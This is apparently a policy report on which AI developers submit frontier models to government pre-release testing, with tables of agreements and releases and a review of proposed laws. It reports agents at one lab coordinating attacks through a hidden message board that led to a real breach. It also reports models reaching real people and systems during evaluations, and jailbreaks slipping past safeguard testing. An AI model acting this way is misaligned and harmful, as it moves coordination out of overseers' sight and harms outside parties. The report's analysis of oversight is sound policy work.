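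On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

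These findings appeared after the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports, so the instruction may not have covered Chinese models at first. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing altogether. That month, the House Homeland Security Committee reported that an even stronger Chinese model had come out. According to the committee, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview.

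If that is right, an open-weight model made the April jump about five months later, which is within UK AISI's range. The committee concluded that it was no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in hacking. Its evidence comes from one of Zhipu's competitors, and the committee was arguing against dependence on Chinese models, so an independent test would be valuable. The committee also wrote that NIST considered Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. That finding was probably newer than the July assessment, because K3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2.

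### What Chinese developers have signed

Few Chinese developers have made international safety commitments. By February 2025 Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had not. The best-known Chinese developers have also not signed the European code.

More Chinese developers have made promises at home. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The companies agreed to test their models for risks, but not to give foreign governments access to them. A Chinese company would also have practical reasons to avoid an agreement with CAISI, which calls Chinese systems "adversary" systems. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

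Chinese law goes further than American law in requiring review before a public launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, decides whether a chatbot may be released to the public.

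This review has a different purpose from CAISI's tests. The Measures ban content that threatens state power or national unity, as well as discrimination and some other harms, so a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects. That may help explain why Kimi K2 Thinking repeated more party talking points in Chinese. The Measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so publishing weights for foreign users may not trigger a review. Other governments can learn little from a Chinese approval about a model's ability to hack or help make weapons.

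### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed sharing test methods, but neither has offered the other early access to models. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, VOA (2026) reported that the warning system was not yet working and that the two governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

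Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no progress on test methods. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

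Shared testing methods could still be useful. If Chinese officials or companies ran the same hacking tests before publishing a model's weights, they might find a problem in time to act, without giving the model to the US government. But each government would have to trust the other's results, and detailed hacking tests can reveal how to attack a system.

### Mistral

Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, has joined more schemes than the Chinese developers. It signed the Seoul commitments and the full European code, but not the White House pledges of 2023 or the accord of 2026. It is not one of CAISI's five partners.

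The European Union's AI Office has had legal power to evaluate Mistral's most advanced models since August 2026, so it doesn't need the company's consent. CAISI could also download Mistral's open models and test them, but its published evaluations of foreign developers have focused on Chinese ones.

### Too late to change the release

Testing published weights can still help people protect themselves. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become freely available. Businesses can also use test results to decide whether to run a model or which filters to add.

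Testing a model after its weights are published cannot affect who has it. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but cites a share valuation from 17 July, so it probably came out at least a month after Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai could use the findings to improve its next model, but not the copies people had already downloaded.

The institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. Moonshot could still have delayed the release or strengthened the safeguards, but it had no agreement with either institute and no duty to respond to them. It then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By late November it had also released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source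 ecosystem* (2026).

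## What gaps in participation do to the oversight of new models

In December 2026, OpenAI was the only one of ten prominent AI developers known to take part fully in all four main arrangements: CAISI's testing agreements, early access for UK AISI, the European code and the White House accord.

| Developer | CAISI agreement | UK AISI early access | The code | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
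| Anthropic | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Not known | In part | Yes |
| Meta | No | Not known | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Not known | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Not known | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Not known | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | Not known | No | No |

A "no" in the CAISI column means neither side has announced an agreement. "In part" covers several situations. xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. Anthropic gave UK AISI Fable 5 but not Mythos 5.1, and Google handed over Gemini Ultra before launch but Gemini 2.5 Pro only afterwards. Fox Business reported that Microsoft has an agreement with the institute, but it is unclear which models, if any, Microsoft has handed over. Six of the ten entries in the British column are unknown, largely because ministers will not say whose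 models the institute tests.

### How many releases a government tested

An agreement lets CAISI test a model, but it doesn't show that CAISI did. The next table lists ten well-known releases from 2026 and any pre-release government tests confirmed by a developer, an official or a press report. It marks Meta's models "None reported" because Meta has announced no agreement with either institute.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Government test before release |
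|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | April | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | US government |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June | US government and UK AISI |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | July | None reported |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August | Not known |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | UK AISI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September | Not known, but not UK AISI |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | October | None reported |
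| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | By November | Not known |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November | Not known |

Four of the five developers in this table had a CAISI agreement. Public statements confirm that a government tested three of the ten models. Another four models came from developers with agreements, so the true number could be as high as seven even if no government tested any of Meta's models.

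The uncertainty about government testing is greatest for some of the strongest models. In November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to the PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Neither has a confirmed government test. An American test of Mythos 5.1 seems likely, because the White House wanted to examine new models before Britain did, but nobody has confirmed one.

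These figures are rough because the ten models are not a random sample and the table has no row for Microsoft or Amazon. System cards may also record tests that news coverage left out. Developers could remove most of the doubt by stating in every system card which government bodies tested the model, and when.

### What reviewers found and what developers changed

OpenAI's repairs are the best documented. Its account of its 2025 work covers the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI's attacks on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how it enforced its rules or trained the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had a similar experience in 2025.

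Government review of Fable 5 had more mixed results. Two governments tried to break the model's safeguards before its June launch, but they missed a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported within days of the launch. Although CAISI's testers did not find the weakness, they gave a second opinion on Anthropic's fix.

In July, UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the models turned from the test environment to real people and organisations. Nobody yet knows how to fix this, and Nolan reports that researchers still do not fully understand why it happened. The clearest change that followed was to the institute's own test controls, but other developers and testers could learn from the finding because the institute published it.

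These cases suggest that government reviewers are most useful when they find a specific fault that the developer can repair. The evidence for larger effects is weaker, and none of the cases shows a developer cancelling a release because of what CAISI or UK AISI found.

### A flagship without a known government test

Meta's absence became more important in October, when the company released Muse Wonder. Its earlier Muse Spark models had trailed the leading models, particularly in hacking. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude. If that claim is roughly right, one of the strongest American models reached the public without a known government test.

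When Meta assessed Muse Wonder without safeguards, it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. It judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be "moderate or lower", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would follow soon, so customers could use the model before outsiders could read that report.

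The case for releasing Muse Wonder therefore depends heavily on its safeguards. Government testers have repeatedly found weaknesses in safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, though Muse Wonder's may be better. Meta also uses private testers, who could find many of the same faults as government testers but would probably lack the government's classified knowledge about weapons.

The risks would increase if Meta published the model's weights, because users could then remove the safeguards its assessment relies on. Constantin wrote on 12 October that the company had not said whether it would publish them. The August framework would not help, because it reportedly exempts open-weight models. Samaa TV's *Meta says AI model hacked third-party service during evaluation*, citing Reuters, gives Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples.

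### Results that outsiders cannot compare

Developers that test their own models choose the tests, the time limits and the tools the models may use. A government office that tested every leading model in the same way could tell a large difference in the models' abilities from a difference in how they were tested.

One example of a useful common measure is DualChem, a new set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, worked on it with CAISI and ran it on about 30 models. The models answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

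Scale's researchers found that models were no more likely to refuse questions that carried a high risk and offered little benefit, although the researchers had expected them to be. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. A single developer's system card could not show that this weakness is common across the industry.

Scale says it keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. CAISI could run such a test on any model the public can buy access to, including Meta's. But like other tests done without the developer's consent, it would take place after release and with the model's filters on. If one large developer stays out, CAISI can still compare the other developers' models with their safeguards off, but it cannot say whether that developer's model is the most dangerous.

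### The advantage of skipping the wait

A developer that skips a 30-day review can gain an extra month in the lead. That mattered little to Meta while its models were behind, but it matters more now that Meta says it has caught up and the top-ranked model changes so often.

Even so, there is no evidence that Meta has gained customers in this way, and its own behaviour suggests that it could accept a month's delay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the delay to a Muse release that Zuckerberg described in September lasted several months. If Meta can wait that long for its own tests, it could probably fit in a government review during the same period.

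Meta's absence could affect the other developers more than it affects Meta. Each has to explain to its investors and staff why it accepts delays and shares sensitive models when a competitor does neither. The five agreements have survived this so far, but they would be more fragile if a company outside the scheme took a clear lead.

### Models at work before any review

Some risks arise long before a model's release, and agreeing to government review does not remove them. The clearest example comes from OpenAI, which, along with Anthropic, has cooperated with CAISI the longest.

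At a security conference in August, two OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face breach back to early May, according to an account that Nolan summarises. Agents evaluating an unreleased model were struggling with security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where the agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, so the behaviour had been developing inside the company for about two months, when no release date would have prompted a review.

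NIST's descriptions of CAISI's agreements include no requirement that developers tell CAISI before their staff or agents start using a new model. The August framework does not solve this, because a company may have been using a model for months by the time the model is ready for review under that framework.

This gap affects both participants and non-participants, so Meta signing an agreement would not close it. Reviewers would need access from the time a company starts using a model internally.

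### Whether a missing signature matters

A sceptic could argue that who has signed matters less than people think. CAISI cannot block a release, and it has stopped publishing its findings. If Meta signed, CAISI might send it a private report, and Meta could ignore the report without the public knowing.

The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers must meet, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out. Buyers can use the results even if a manufacturer dislikes them. By contrast, CAISI's tests currently give the public neither information nor enforceable standards.

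OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic rebuilt a safeguard, although nobody could have forced either company to do so. Developers have their own reasons to fix such faults, since customers will not trust an agent that strangers can take over. A private report to a willing company gets faults like these fixed, and a developer that stays out of government review loses that benefit for itself and its users.

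The sceptic's argument is stronger when a finding would be expensive to act on. If CAISI concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release at all, the developer could lose a large investment by withholding it. There is no public record of a developer doing so after a voluntary review. An agreement that gives CAISI no power to block a release or publish its findings might then achieve very little.

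If Meta signed, its products would probably become somewhat safer, but its decisions would probably not become more accountable to the public. The safety gain is still worth having. To make Meta more accountable, CAISI would also have to resume publishing, which would make the five developers that have already signed more accountable too.

### Remedies and whom they reach

Several laws and proposals would reach developers that have not agreed to anything. They differ in who would do the checking.

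| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it reaches | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill under revision | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Private assessors for the largest developers |
| House bill of 10 November | Proposed | Developers of advanced models | NSA, before release |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Companies with costly, high-earning AI systems | Mainly the companies, with Homeland Security able to order a shutdown |
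| California's law | In force | Large developers | Mainly the developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers | Mainly the developers |
| Illinois's law | Audits start in 2028 | Large developers | Outside auditors |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Companies that let them in | Private evaluators |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

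The other duties depend on size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows it. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Meta would almost certainly qualify, given its spending plans.

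Very large developers would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the licensed assessor judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would address any problems, and the assessor would have another week to judge whether that response was adequate. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

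If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident involving certain kinds of misuse or loss of control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

This would close several of the gaps that voluntary agreements leave. The licensed assessments and the emergency power both cover a company's internal use of its models. Publishing a model's weights could count as a substantial modification, which would require a new public report. Each report would have to describe how much third parties helped assess the model, which might fill in some of the unknown entries in the table of releases.

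But the bill's testing and audit provisions do not require CAISI or any other agency to examine a model before release. A private assessor might lack the classified knowledge that makes government tests of weapons risks valuable. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first assessments might not start until the middle of 2028 or later. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies could wait up to a year after it licensed the first available assessor.

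The bill's future is uncertain. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full House by then. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement.

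#### Other federal proposals

The November bill described earlier would address Meta's absence most directly, because it would require developers to submit models to the NSA and generally wait for the result.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings test would exclude a model at launch, since it would have no earnings from the year before.

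The bill also has a gap in the area that prompted it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model and began in a test. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

In June the House Science Committee approved another bill, Obernolte's proposal to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would not compel developers to take part, so Meta could still refuse, but it could make signing more attractive to a company worried about the centre's future.

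#### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Meta, a California company, has to comply whether or not it signs an agreement with the federal government. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy across the country and abroad.

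New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits, which the other two states do not. These laws cover companies that voluntary schemes do not, but they mainly address secrecy, and none requires a developer to give a government its model to test before release.

Congress could also weaken the three state frontier laws. Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could have affected all three laws. The July bill would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed keeping stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes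 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under that proposal, Illinois could probably keep its audits if they went further than the federal ones.

#### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Like the accord's auditors, these evaluators could notice problems that a 30-day review would miss. They might have seen the agents' message board at OpenAI weeks before the breach.

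A weakness of outside evaluators is that they depend on the company. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit their access or stop using them altogether. Zuckerberg favours a wide network of outside advisers and evaluators, and says Meta already works with independent experts. A company could therefore support outside evaluation while staying out of government testing.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would play if companies built their own evaluation systems. One reasonable division would have embedded evaluators watch development and government testers examine weapons risks. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen private evaluation by giving assessors a legal right of access and requiring them to report any important limits on it.

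### The case against compulsory review

The government may not be able to carry out compulsory review. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal to make CAISI evaluation mandatory before a model's release. CAISI could not block a model under the proposal, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without a deadline, a shortage of staff would leave finished models waiting for months. Either way, Congress would first have to fund a much larger CAISI.

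Defining a "critical safety incident" is also difficult. The institute compares it to defining reportable incidents under a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Officials had still not settled the definition after four years, and AI models change much faster than that.

A power to block releases could also be misused. Officials barely explained the suspension of Fable 5, so a company that had quarrelled with the administration would have good reason to fear a permanent power of this kind. The FRONTIER Act limits the danger somewhat by requiring written reasons for an emergency order and a statement of what would end it, but a member of the president's cabinet would still make the final decision.

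Testing carries risks. In August, Irregular, the private firm testing Muse Spark 1.1, said a problem with its test environment had caused the model to breach another company's systems. The month before, UK AISI's tests had let models reach real people. If a law required many more tests before testers had solved these problems, the tests could cause some of the harm the law was meant to prevent.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says safety is an engineering problem and that market pressure will hold companies to account. Zuckerberg argues that the legal and financial consequences of causing harm already push developers to be careful. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent gives these arguments some support. They are less convincing for rare disasters, because the damage could far exceed what a company can pay, and a lawsuit would not undo it.

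The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, is more concerned about having many different rules. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The group's argument supports a single set of rules and is compatible with making them compulsory.

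Small developers would have the strongest complaint about cost, but the federal proposals mostly spare them. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it focuses on a "handful of companies", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Foreign competition is harder to deal with, because an American law could delay Meta's next model while a Chinese developer published comparable weights without waiting.

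Most of these objections are stronger against a government veto than against compulsory access. Congress could require the largest developers to give CAISI access to each new flagship model for a fixed period, let them release it afterwards, and require CAISI to publish a short account of what it had tested. Officials could not use such a rule to hold back a company they disliked, and Meta would have no advantage over competitors that already cooperate. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning would still apply, because a fixed period is of little use if CAISI has no staff free to run the tests.
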